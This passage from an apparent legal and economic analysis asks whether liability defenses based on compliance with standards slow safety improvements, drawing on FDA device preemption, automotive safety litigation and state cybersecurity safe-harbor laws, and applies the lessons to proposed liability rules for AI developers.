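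If the pattern is causal, a defense that prevented lawsuits would bring new devices to market sooner but remove some of the pressure to make them safer. For a safety technique, the delay matters most if the company already has an improvement and is waiting for a case to end. If it has no improvement yet, the lawsuits may prompt it to start the research.

Exposure to lawsuits did more harm in the market for implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the same two economists examined lawsuits that patients brought against DuPont, which had supplied a material for jaw implants, after the implant maker went bankrupt. Large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers because the possible damages far exceeded what they earned from these small sales. Innovation then fell sharply across many kinds of permanent implant, compared with devices that did not depend on these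 suppliers. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

The implant study is good evidence that liability can suppress innovation when it falls on a firm with little to gain from the product and little control over its design. A company that supplies computing power or a small software component to an AI developer might react the same way. The leading developers differ because they design their models and earn most of the revenue from them.

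The threat of a lawsuit can affect innovation differently from an actual lawsuit. Galasso and Luo cite their own 2017 study, which found that device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability, compared with states that had not. Doctors who worry less about being sued may be less willing to pay for equipment that reduces risk. Here, reducing doctors' liability weakened the incentive to invent safer devices, much as the freezing hypothesis predicts.

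The pressure also depends on whether plaintiffs can learn about accidents. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device send some reports of malfunctions and injuries to a database the public could not see. The database collected 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that public reports predicted litigation, while additional hidden reports had no effect. Secrecy therefore gave manufacturers some of the protection of preemption without requiring them to meet any standard. For AI developers, rules about reporting incidents may matter as much as the wording of a liability defense.

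### What changed after *Riegel*

Galasso and Luo also used *Riegel* as a natural experiment. They compared approved devices with cleared devices that had unusually many problem reports, because those cleared devices were the closest match in risk. After 2008, litigation over the approved devices fell relative to the cleared ones. The link between litigation and fewer new products also disappeared among approved devices, perhaps because the remaining lawsuits concerned manufacturing mistakes rather than designs.

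They then used the change in the law to estimate how litigation affects new products, and again found that it reduces them, by more than in the simple comparison. This estimate assumes that *Riegel* influenced new products only by reducing actual litigation. That is doubtful, because the ruling also reduced the threat of lawsuits for companies that nobody had sued. Some of these companies may have introduced more devices because a dangerous one would now cost them less.

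Gentry and McMichael (2020) found in *Responses to Liability Immunization* that after *Riegel*, approvals in high-risk product categories increased relative to those in low-risk categories. Doctors also changed their treatment patterns, which Gentry and McMichael interpret as a sign that the ruling shifted liability from manufacturers to doctors.

An increase in approvals is evidence against the idea that immunity stops all innovation. It fits the narrower prediction that immunity weakens the incentive to reduce risk, because companies moved toward the categories where immunity was worth the most. Patients may still have benefited, since a risky implant can be better than no treatment. The numbers of approvals and lawsuits don't show whether the average device became safer or more dangerous after 2008.

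The change in 2008 was also smaller than it looks. The Wisconsin court listed six federal appeals courts that had already accepted preemption for approved devices before *Riegel* and only one that had rejected it, so manufacturers had had substantial protection for years. Comparing the periods before and after the ruling measures only the move from probable to nearly certain immunity. It could easily understate what would happen if a legislature suddenly gave full protection to an industry that had none.

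### The approval process has effects of its own

Of the devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017, manufacturers had recalled 27.1 percent of the approved ones by the end of 2019, compared with 10.7 percent of the cleared ones. For the most serious class of recall, the figures were 5.2 and 0.8 percent. The FDA reserves approval for devices that can kill a patient when they fail, so the difference should not be blamed on immunity.

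Even among equally dangerous devices, approval and clearance differ in more than liability. The maker of an approved device needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, and this process could slow improvements even if patients were free to sue. Clearance also discourages change, although cleared devices have no immunity under *Riegel*, because a manufacturer has to show that its device resembles a predecessor, which gets harder the more the design differs.

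*Blunt* partly separates the effect of expected immunity from the effect of waiting for FDA approval. The FDA had already approved the redesigned defibrillator, so waiting for approval cannot explain why the original was still on sale seven months later. The expectation of immunity might explain it, but so might leftover stock, production limits or a judgment that the risk was tiny.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) studies the reverse case, in which the FDA reduced its requirements for some established types of device but not others. Deregulation increased the quantity and quality of new technologies, especially among smaller and less experienced companies. More companies entered the market, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Severe adverse events did not increase overall, and they declined for mature technologies and where liability was higher.

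Rogers interprets the decline as a sign that standards and liability can partly replace advance review. When a device type moves from approval to clearance, its makers can change the design more freely. They also lose preemption, which gives them a financial reason to make the device safer. The results suggest that heavy advance review can hold back improvement, and that relaxing it is less dangerous when injured people can sue. They do not support relaxing review while keeping preemption.

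For AI, this suggests that legislators should be careful about copying the immunity without the oversight. An approved device gets immunity after an agency has examined it in detail, and its manufacturer must keep reporting injuries and new research. A defense for developers that adopted a published standard would offer similar protection with much less scrutiny. It would avoid the delays of advance approval, but nobody would have examined the particular model before its developer became immune.

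### Doctors move toward the standard the law names

Doctors can change how they practice to match the standard the law holds them to. American courts once compared doctors with others in their own locality, and states switched to a national standard at different times. The economist Michael Frakes used these switches in a 2013 study, *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*. He estimated that after a state adopted the national standard, the gap between its rates of various treatments and procedures and the national rates shrank by 30 to 50 percent.

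This is stronger evidence than Peters's observation that doctors are slow to adopt new guidelines, because Frakes compares states that changed their rule with states that did not. But the comparison is valid only if nothing else pushed treatment rates in the states that changed toward the national average at the same time. Frakes found no accompanying change in patients' health.

After the change, it seems that states where doctors performed a procedure unusually often would do less of it, and states where they seldom performed it would do more. A defense tied to a named practice could therefore quickly bring careless AI developers up to that practice, but also bring careful ones back down to it. The change had no effect on health, which suggests that more uniform practice is not necessarily better. A single switch from one standard to another also can't show how firms would respond to a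 standard that changes every few months.

### Approving updates to AI devices in advance

The supplement system is cumbersome for software that a manufacturer might retrain every month. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes to a device. A change that follows the plan needs no new application. In its 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe each planned change, explain how they will develop, test and release it, and assess its benefits and risks.

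Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its plan could let it retrain the software on more photographs and release the new version if, on a specified test, that version detects at least as many cases without raising more false alarms. The company would normally have to apply again if it wanted the software to diagnose a different disease, and it would generally need the FDA's agreement to change the plan itself. The software could therefore improve quickly while the test stayed the same. If researchers discovered that the test missed errors in photographs from older cameras, the company could keep releasing versions that passed it until somebody revised the plan.

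Whether preemption covers changes under a plan depends first on how the device reached the market. Most AI-enabled devices go through clearance, and under *Lohr* a plan attached to a clearance should not block ordinary claims over the device's design. For an approved device, the closest guide is *Blunt*, in which the Wisconsin court based preemption on the FDA's approval of the particular version Medtronic sold. A manufacturer could argue that when the FDA approves a plan, it approves every version the plan permits, so a patient who demands a different update is asking for an additional state requirement.

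The argument is plausible but may not succeed. In *Riegel*, the Court relied on the fact that the FDA had reviewed the device and had required the manufacturer to follow its specifications almost exactly. When a plan sets out a method and a minimum score, the FDA has not examined the version that injures a patient. A court might therefore distinguish between a narrow plan, which specifies the change almost completely, and a broad one, which leaves important choices to the manufacturer. A patient would have a stronger claim if the manufacturer skipped a test that the plan required, because the lawsuit would enforce the federal requirement rather than add to it.

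A company that never uses its plan may be the harder case, because the plan permits updates without necessarily requiring them. Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan only if the device remains safe and effective without any change, and the original version would keep its approval. Under the reasoning in *Blunt*, a patient injured by that version could not sue over its design merely because the company had permission to release a safer one. The plan would remove the delay in getting approval but give the company no new financial reason to update. To create one, the FDA would have to make certain updates a condition of approval, so that failing to release them would violate a federal requirement.

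## Did compliance defenses slow safety improvements in cars and their software?

The history of cars offers little evidence that compliance defenses slowed safety improvements, partly because American carmakers have rarely had strong ones. A carmaker that meets every federal standard usually still has to defend its design to a jury, unlike the maker of an FDA-approved device.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets those standards. It does not approve cars before they go on sale, so each manufacturer certifies its own compliance. Congress described the standards as minimums and added a savings clause, under which meeting a standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law."

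### When a federal standard can still block a lawsuit

The U.S. Supreme Court found an exception in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier was seriously injured when her 1987 Honda Accord, which had seat belts but no airbag, hit a tree. The federal standard required automatic protection, such as an airbag or a belt that fastens itself, in only some new cars, and it let manufacturers choose the device. The Court concluded, by 5 votes to 4, that the government had deliberately allowed this variety because it wanted several devices to spread gradually, partly to learn which worked best and partly to avoid a public backlash. A state-law duty to put airbags in every car would have obstructed that plan, so federal law preempted Geier's claim despite the savings clause.

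The ruling protected manufacturers that had chosen something other than an airbag, but it came too late to slow the spread of airbags because Congress had already required them in all new passenger cars by the 1998 model year. But some lower courts had accepted the same argument earlier, so manufacturers may have expected protection while they could still choose whether to install airbags.

*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) narrowed the exception. Thanh Williamson died in a 1993 Mazda minivan, in a seat that had only a lap belt. The standard allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt there, and Mazda argued that a lawsuit would take the choice away. The Court let the case proceed because regulators had allowed the choice mainly to save money, and preserving it was not an important goal. A standard that merely allows an older design therefore does not protect that design from lawsuits.

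### Texas presumes that a compliant car is good enough

Texas gives manufacturers more protection. Under a 2003 statute, courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable if its design met the mandatory federal standards for the risk that caused the injury. The plaintiff can overturn the presumption by showing that those standards were inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's judgment of their adequacy.

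The Texas Court of Appeals' *Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc. v. Reavis* (2021) involved an extremely outdated federal standard for seat strength. Another driver hit the Reavis family's 2002 Lexus from behind at more than 45 miles per hour. The front seats bent backward, the parents slid up them, and their heads struck their two small children, who suffered severe brain injuries. The seats were more than six times as strong as the standard required, but the standard was so low that a lawn chair could pass it. It had not changed significantly since 1967, and Toyota's expert agreed that the standard, taken in isolation, had proven inadequate. The court held that the plaintiffs had overcome the presumption, and it upheld a judgment of about $194 million against Toyota Motor.

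*Reavis* is a weak precedent because the parties ended the case before a higher court could review it. In January 2022, the Texas Supreme Court granted their joint motion to dismiss the main appeal (*Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc. v. Reavis*, 2022). In a companion appeal, it vacated the lower court's judgment without considering the merits (Supreme Court of Texas, *Orders Pronounced January 7, 2022*, 2022).

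The evidence in the case showed that every carmaker greatly exceeded the 1967 seatback standard. But Toyota designed the Lexus before Texas enacted its presumption, so the example shows only that manufacturers will exceed an obsolete standard when compliance is merely evidence in their defense. It doesn't show whether they would still do so once the presumption protects them.

The jury also saw an internal Toyota document that listed the delay of NHTSA safety regulations as a "win" for its safety and regulatory group. This is direct evidence that a regulated firm may welcome slow revision of safety standards. Revision is slow. Congress told NHTSA in 2021 to update the seatback standard, according to a brief that the law firm Gupta Wessler (2025) filed for the plaintiff in a later case. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Congress ordered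 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015, and that by 2022 it had finished six, all late.

In 2024, the Supreme Court of Texas made the presumption harder to overturn in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*. Milburn was riding in the back of a 2011 Honda Odyssey whose middle seat belt could be detached from its lower anchor so that the seat could fold flat. Somebody had left it detached, and she buckled only the part that crossed her chest. A crash left her quadriplegic. When her lawyers asked 53 people to fasten a detached belt, 50 did it wrong. A jury found that the federal standard was inadequate, but the supreme court reversed, 7 to 2.

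The court reasoned that if proof of a dangerous design were enough to overturn the presumption, the presumption would add nothing. Milburn needed evidence about the standard itself, for example that NHTSA had ignored the risk of misuse. But the agency had weighed that risk in 2004 and expressly allowed this type of belt in folding seats. Honda's representative testified that the company had run no usability study because the belt "wasn't a new technology". A best-practice defense might encourage that sort of complacency, although nothing in the testimony connects it to the presumption.

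Under the opinion, a manufacturer can lose the protection before anyone revises the standard. This could happen if a major change in technology, or new data about injuries, showed that the standard was no longer adequate when the manufacturer made the product. Only products made after the change would be affected.

The presumption also covers only the risk that the standard governs. In an earlier case, the same court refused to apply it to an airbag that failed to deploy, because the federal crash tests assumed that airbags would deploy. The Fifth Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, upheld a trial judge who had rejected Honda's broad description of the risk as injury in a side-impact collision. By the same logic, an AI developer could not use a standard on jailbreaks to defend a model that had deceived its user.

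The Texas court counted ten other states with similar presumptions. Kansas's version is the most favorable to new techniques. A plaintiff there can overturn the presumption by proving that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions, which is close to an ordinary negligence claim.

### Automatic braking spread before any rule required it

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. It began as an expensive extra. On the 2014 Jeep Grand Cherokee, it was standard on two versions and optional on two others. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Jeep can be sued over girl's death in north Phoenix* put the manufacturer's cost at about $100. But a plaintiff's lawyer complained in Insurance Journal's *Arizona High Court Rules Jeep Can Be Sued Over Girl's Death* (2022) that buyers who wanted it often also had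 to pay for leather seats and a moonroof.

Ratings were an early source of pressure on carmakers. NHTSA publishes five-star safety ratings for new cars, and from model year 2010 it included forward collision warning, which alerts the driver but does not brake. By 2015 it also recommended automatic braking. In March 2016, twenty carmakers promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, that they would make automatic braking standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022.

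The federal government required automatic emergency braking (AEB) only after most new cars already had it. NHTSA refused a petition for a requirement in 2017, Congress ordered one in 2021, and the agency issued the rule in May 2024. NHTSA puts the share of new cars with some form of AEB at 90 percent, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026).

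Under the 2016 promise, a system could qualify by slowing the car by only 10 miles per hour in a test at 12 or 25 miles per hour. The federal rule is much stricter. It requires a car to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year.

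Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2024) made small changes and kept the September 2029 deadline. The industry's main trade association then sued, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite that title, the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA makes the extension final.

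One reason the agency's administrator gave was that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". Cars from the 2025 model year still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. But the systems had improved. When the motorists' association AAA compared a few 2017 and 2018 cars with their 2024 successors in tests at up to 35 miles per hour, the older cars avoided about half of the collisions and the newer ones avoided all of them. This counts against a freeze in which manufacturers lost interest once they reached the level they had promised in 2016. Even if progress had slowed after that promise, the slowdown would be weak evidence about liability defenses, because the promise gave no manufacturer immunity.

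### Did lawsuits speed it up?

Some injured people argued that a car without automatic braking was defective. In 2015 a Jeep Grand Cherokee without the feature hit Melissa Varela's stopped car at high speed, injuring her and killing her four-year-old daughter. Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, argued that federal law preempted her lawsuit. No federal standard on automatic braking existed, so the company relied on NHTSA's decision not to write one. It said the agency had chosen to leave manufacturers free to innovate.

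In 2019 the Arizona Court of Appeals accepted a version of this argument and dismissed a lawsuit over a 2008 Nissan Rogue. The Arizona Supreme Court rejected it in *Varela v. FCA US LLC, et al* (2022). The justices accepted that an agency's decision not to regulate can preempt state law, but only if the agency clearly conveys that the matter is best left unregulated. NHTSA had used ratings and guidance to encourage carmakers to install automatic braking, without claiming in them that states must stay out.

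The ruling allowed the case to continue without deciding that the Jeep was defective. Varela had a strong argument because the same manufacturer already sold the same model with the feature. Fiat Chrysler replied that its Jeep had met every federal standard and that such lawsuits can hold back the development of new features. *As We Approach our Autonomous Future*, a commentary from Marquette University Law School, raises the broader possibility that juries may come to regard ordinary cars as defective if self-driving cars prove much safer.

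These rulings are unlikely to have driven adoption. The Arizona Supreme Court decided *Varela* six months before the carmakers' own deadline, when most new cars already had automatic braking. Fear of lawsuits could have mattered earlier, and making the feature standard did reduce a carmaker's liability risk. But the technology kept spreading between 2019 and 2022, when carmakers in Arizona had a favorable appellate ruling to rely on.

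Ratings fit the timing better, because they came first and applied to every model. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that nearly all the major carmakers, through their trade group, obtained a one-year delay in tougher rating criteria, which suggests that ratings affect sales. The threat of regulation probably mattered too, since a voluntary promise can forestall a mandatory rule.

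No comparison separates the effects of these pressures. The same companies faced the ratings, the promise, the prospect of a rule and the risk of lawsuits in the same years, and they sold the same cars in states with and without a compliance presumption. Falling sensor prices would also have spread the technology to some extent anyway. This history shows that a safety technique can reach nearly every new car without a court ruling or a mandate, but not how much a complete defense would have sped up or slowed its spread.

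### Headlights that the standard did not allow

Adaptive headlights keep the high beam on and dim only the part that would dazzle another driver. European drivers had them for years while American drivers did not, because the American standard required separate high and low beams and had no category for a beam that combined the two. In 2013, Toyota petitioned NHTSA to change the standard. The agency proposed a change in 2018 and adopted it in February 2022, after Congress ordered it to act. The American test still differed from the European one, so manufacturers could not simply switch on the systems they sold abroad.

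Here a standard clearly did delay a better technique, by about nine years counting only from the petition. The standard prohibited the technique, so even a firm that wanted to use it could not. Stronger liability would not have helped, since a court cannot require equipment that federal law forbids. In the earlier example, a defense that covered only technique A, and not anything safer, would have a similar but milder effect.

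### Rules for updating cars after sale

Two United Nations regulations adopted in 2020 take another approach to fast-changing technology, regulating how a manufacturer manages its software but letting the manufacturer choose its techniques. The European Union, Japan and other members of a UN agreement on vehicle approval apply these regulations, but the United States does not belong to the agreement.

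Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to have a management system for finding and assessing threats, monitoring attacks on its cars, and dealing with new vulnerabilities within a reasonable time. The manufacturer must report on its monitoring at least once a year, and its certificate lasts no more than three years. Regulation 156, on software updates, requires the manufacturer to keep track of which software each type of car runs, protect updates from tampering, and check whether an update affects anything that regulators approved. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

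Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to keep addressing new threats, whereas a manufacturer could meet a dated standard that named a particular type of encryption once and then ignore later threats. Regulation 156 is less demanding, because it governs how a manufacturer updates its cars but does not require the manufacturer to make them safer. Both regulations, like the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, let a company keep its processes in order and still choose mediocre protections.

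Regulation 155 pushed an old design off the EU market, the opposite of what preemption did for the original Medtronic defibrillator. Since July 2024 the regulation has applied to all new cars there, including older designs, and Porsche withdrew its gasoline-powered Macan instead of re-engineering it. But the regulation is a condition for selling a car, not a defense against lawsuits.

Over-the-air updates reduce the expense that made courts reluctant to require retrofits. A software fix can reach most of a carmaker's fleet within weeks at very little cost per car, whereas many owners never bring their cars in for a traditional recall. American law requires manufacturers to fix safety defects for free even if the car met every standard. NHTSA could therefore still order repairs from a carmaker that had a perfect defense in court. A liability defense for AI developers would not come with a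 similar power to order repairs unless legislators created one.

Tesla's Autopilot shows the limits of an inexpensive software fix. The system steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must stay attentive. After NHTSA, the federal regulator, investigated crashes for two years, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, though it said it disagreed with the agency's analysis. The software update added more prominent alerts, extra checks when the driver turned Autopilot on, and suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

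In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. The agency had found 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update, and it objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The update could have prevented other crashes, so these 20 do not prove that it failed. A manufacturer that can update cars cheaply may still choose a mild remedy, especially if a stronger one would annoy customers. AI developers face a similar choice when a stricter safeguard would make a model refuse more requests.

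### Tesla's defense that its car was advanced for 2019

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for his phone, went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

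In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the awards against Tesla as $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

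The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more features: a restriction to keep Autopilot from working on roads like this one, a camera-based check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla with three other business groups, objects that none of these was customary in 2019. It cites a Florida statute under which a court must judge a product by the state of the art when the company made it, not when the injury occurred.

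This argument combines two tests, custom and technological advancement. The statute refers to scientific and technical knowledge, which is closer to the second. Engineers can know very well how to build a feature that few cars have. General Motors, for example, had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and watched the driver with a camera. The brief is stronger on the third feature, because a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for no reason and be hit from behind.

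Florida also has a presumption for products that comply with government standards, but the brief does not rely on it, probably because no federal standard specified how a system like Autopilot should keep drivers attentive. The brief uses compliance mainly against punitive damages, arguing that Florida courts typically refuse them when a product met all applicable standards. That agrees with what Hurwitz and Lu found in other states. The trial court still let the punitive award stand. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

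The Chamber warns in its brief that the verdict will work as an "innovation tax". It argues that the jury faulted Tesla for omitting three features only because the car had Autopilot, so Tesla might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance. This resembles Parchomovsky and Stein's complaint that liability favors conventional technology. But a system that takes over steering can make drivers less attentive, and a manufacturer that introduces this risk has a reason to reduce it. The three features would have made Autopilot safer without requiring Tesla to give it up.

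The effect of a reversal on safety techniques would depend on its grounds. If the appeals court holds that Tesla did not need features its rivals had not widely adopted, Florida carmakers will have something close to a customary-practice defense for driver assistance. If it removes only the punitive damages, carmakers will still have to pay for injuries that a better system would have prevented.

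## Do cybersecurity safe harbors keep firms up to date?

Since 2018, several American states have given companies a defense against lawsuits over stolen data if their security programs follow a recognized framework. Most of these laws tie the defense to the framework's current version, but nobody has yet shown that this keeps companies up to date. The laws and the history of the frameworks show how much outdated practice the defense allows.

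### What Ohio's law requires

*Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) traces the first of these laws to a 2012 breach at the insurer Nationwide. In five years of investigations and settlement talks, nobody could say what "reasonable" security meant. Ohio's attorney general then convened a group of experts, who concluded that trying to scare businesses had not worked and proposed an economic reward instead.

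The law took effect on November 2, 2018, as chapter 1354 of the Ohio Revised Code, *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*. To qualify, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity program that "reasonably conforms" to a framework listed in the statute. The listed frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, several more detailed NIST publications, the controls of the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of international standards. Hospitals, banks and other regulated companies can rely on certain federal security rules instead. A company that takes payment cards can combine the card industry's standard with another framework.

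In return, the company gets an affirmative defense to tort claims that poor security caused a breach. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* notes that the defense does not cover breach of contract or statutory violations. Proving that a program qualifies may also be hard because many of the frameworks are general.

The word "reasonably" gives a company some leeway in how closely its program matches the framework, but not in whether it follows the program. A company could therefore lose the defense by falling short of an ambitious program when it could have kept the defense by following a modest one.

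Under two provisions, a company could lose the defense even between editions. Its program must be designed to protect against "any anticipated threats or hazards", and the program's scale must reflect several factors, including "the cost and availability of tools to improve information security". Suppose a free tool that blocks a common attack has been available for two years and a company has never installed it. A plaintiff could argue that the program was inadequate, much as the cargo owners in *The T.J. Hooper* pointed to cheap radios. The company could reply that the statute only requires a program "based on" these factors, and that it had considered the tool and decided against it. If courts accept the plaintiff's reading, Ohio's law contains a mild technological-advancement test. Otherwise, the factor mostly requires companies to keep records showing that they considered such tools.

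### How long an old edition lasted

An Ohio company has one year from the publication of a revision to its framework to conform to the new version. NIST published version 1.1 of its Cybersecurity Framework in April 2018 and version 2.0 on February 26, 2024. An Ohio company could therefore rely on version 1.1 from November 2, 2018 until February 26, 2025, or nearly six years and four months.

By the end of that period, version 1.1 was 82 months old. Only 12 of those months came from the grace period, and the other 70 passed before NIST published a new edition. A six-month grace period, like Connecticut's, would have moved the deadline only to August 2024. Legislators can easily shorten a grace period, but doing so here would have made much less difference than more frequent revision.

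A company that combines frameworks may get more time to update. If two or more of them change, the company has until one year after the latest revision to adopt all the changes. NIST revised Special Publication 800-171, another document on Ohio's list, in May 2024, so a company that combined it with the Cybersecurity Framework had until May 2025 to adopt both revisions. Read literally, this rule would let a company that follows several frameworks keep postponing its updates, as long as a new revision arrived before each deadline. A court might well reject that reading because it would defeat the purpose of the deadline.

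The statute is also out of date in a smaller way, because it lists NIST's framework under the title of version 1.1, "framework for improving critical infrastructure cybersecurity". NIST dropped that title for version 2.0, so a company could argue that version 1.1 is still the current edition of the document the statute names. The argument is weak, since version 2.0 plainly replaces version 1.1, but Texas legislators used the old title again in 2025.

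### Did the old edition hold anyone back?

Relying on version 1.1 probably did not freeze security practices much, because the framework names outcomes more than techniques. One outcome is that "data-at-rest is protected", which means that a company must secure the data it stores, but the framework does not specify a method of encryption. Another is that a company checks its users' identity in a way that suits the risk, so it could replace login codes sent by text message with physical security keys, which are harder to steal remotely, without waiting for NIST to update the framework.

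But the company could also keep using text messages, even under version 2.0. The most prominent change in that version was a new set of outcomes about how management oversees cybersecurity, so a company that stayed with version 1.1 until 2025 mostly missed advice on governance. A company can follow the latest version of a framework this general and still use outdated techniques.

Ray (2022), in *Ohio's Data Protection Act and/as a Process-Based Approach to "Reasonable" Security*, sees this flexibility as a strength. In Ray's view, Ohio in effect defines reasonable security as a process for assessing and managing risk. A company that follows such a process can respond to a new attack long before anyone revises a standard. But it can also assess its risks thoroughly and change nothing. A court then has to decide whether that response was reasonable, which is close to the question Ohio's experts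 were trying to settle in advance.

### Forced password changes

A standard that names a technique can do more harm. For years, many organizations made their staff change passwords every few months, on the theory that a stolen password would soon stop working. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this theory in 2010, using old passwords from more than 7,700 university accounts. For about 41 percent of the accounts, an attacker who knew the old password and had a copy of the encrypted password file could work out the new one within seconds. People who must keep choosing new passwords tend to make small, predictable changes to the old one, such as replacing a 1 with a 2.

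NIST reversed its advice in June 2017. In its revised guidelines on digital identity, it advised organizations not to require routine password changes, and to require a change only when there was evidence that someone had obtained the password. NIST turned that advice into a prohibition in 2025. These guidelines are not on Ohio's list, but Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, is. The catalog continued to call for a maximum password lifetime until September 2020, three years after NIST changed its advice.

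The payment card industry took longer to relax its rule that passwords must be changed at least every 90 days. Version 4.0 of its standard was published on March 31, 2022, almost five years after NIST's reversal. It lets companies avoid the 90-day change only if they require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, or continuously analyze the security of each account. The previous version remained valid until March 31, 2024.

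Nevada has a liability shield that rests on such a standard. Crowell & Moring describe a state law, in force since 2010, that protects companies from damages over a breach unless they were grossly negligent or acted intentionally. To be protected, a company that accepts payment cards must comply with the current version of the card standard. In 2018 that version still required regular password changes, although NIST had advised against them. A Nevada retailer that followed NIST's advice that year would have put its protection at risk, while a rival that kept the discredited practice would not.

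An Ohio retailer could avoid the 90-day rule by relying on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework alone. A long list of acceptable frameworks lets a company drop one that has become outdated, but it also lets the company choose whichever is easiest to meet.

The Nevada law probably didn't cause the delay. Card companies enforce their standard through contracts, so most retailers would have kept the 90-day rule even without a liability shield. The law gave them another reason not to drop the rule early. A defense for AI developers that named a particular test could likewise give them a reason to keep using it after researchers found it misleading.

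### How other states changed the formula

Most later laws borrow from Ohio's, but they differ in the protection they give a company and how quickly it must update its security program. Texas's law calls punitive damages "exemplary damages".

| State and year in force | What a qualifying company gains | What it must follow | Time to adopt a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Defense to tort claims | A listed framework | One year |
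| Utah, 2021 | Defense to claims over security, response and notice | A listed framework, a relevant regulation or its own reasonable program | One year, or a reasonable time for regulations |
| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages | A listed framework | Six months |
| Iowa, 2023 | Defense to tort claims | A listed framework, plus minimum spending | The framework's own deadline, but no more than one year |
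| Tennessee, 2024; Nebraska, 2025 | No class-action liability unless grossly negligent or worse | No framework | None |
| Texas, 2025 | No exemplary damages, for companies with fewer than 250 employees | A program scaled to its size | One year, or the standard's own date if later |
| Oklahoma, 2026 | No civil penalties, and a defense to suits under its breach law | "Reasonable safeguards" and notice of breaches | None |

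Connecticut combines the shortest grace period with one of the smallest rewards. According to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2021), an amendment replaced a full affirmative defense with a ban on punitive damages and set the grace period at six months. Curtiss doubts this will persuade many companies to participate and thinks smaller organizations may find six months impossible. Companies that comply with applicable standards usually avoid punitive damages anyway, so the reward is even smaller than it looks.

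To qualify for Iowa's safe harbor, a company must also spend at least as much on its cybersecurity program as its "maximum probable loss", the damage a breach could cause multiplied by the probability of a breach. Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) gives the example of a company that expects a $5 million loss and must therefore spend at least $5 million.

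Like any rule based on spending, this test can penalize efficiency. A company that reduced its probable loss to $2 million with a well-designed program costing $1 million would have to spend another $1 million to get the defense. Curtiss adds that companies could exploit poor data on breaches to understate their probable loss. Iowa's other requirements are more useful for keeping companies up to date, since a company must continually evaluate and mitigate threats and recalculate its probable loss at least once a year.

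Utah's *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021) comes closest to making the defense depend on whether a company ignored a known fix. A company loses the defense if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to take known remedies within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. If a software supplier warns a company about a flaw and provides a patch in March, and hackers exploit the still-unpatched flaw in September, the company may lose the defense even though the security framework it follows has not changed. In Ohio, the company would have a better chance of arguing that its program as a whole still conformed to the framework.

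Utah's exception has a gap, because a company's own risk assessment does not count as actual notice. This encourages companies to look for weaknesses without fear of losing the defense over what they find. But a company whose assessment finds an unpatched server could leave it unpatched and argue that it never had notice. Utah also lets a company design its own program instead of following a framework, as long as it adjusts the program to "changes or new circumstances", whether or not a standards body has issued an update.

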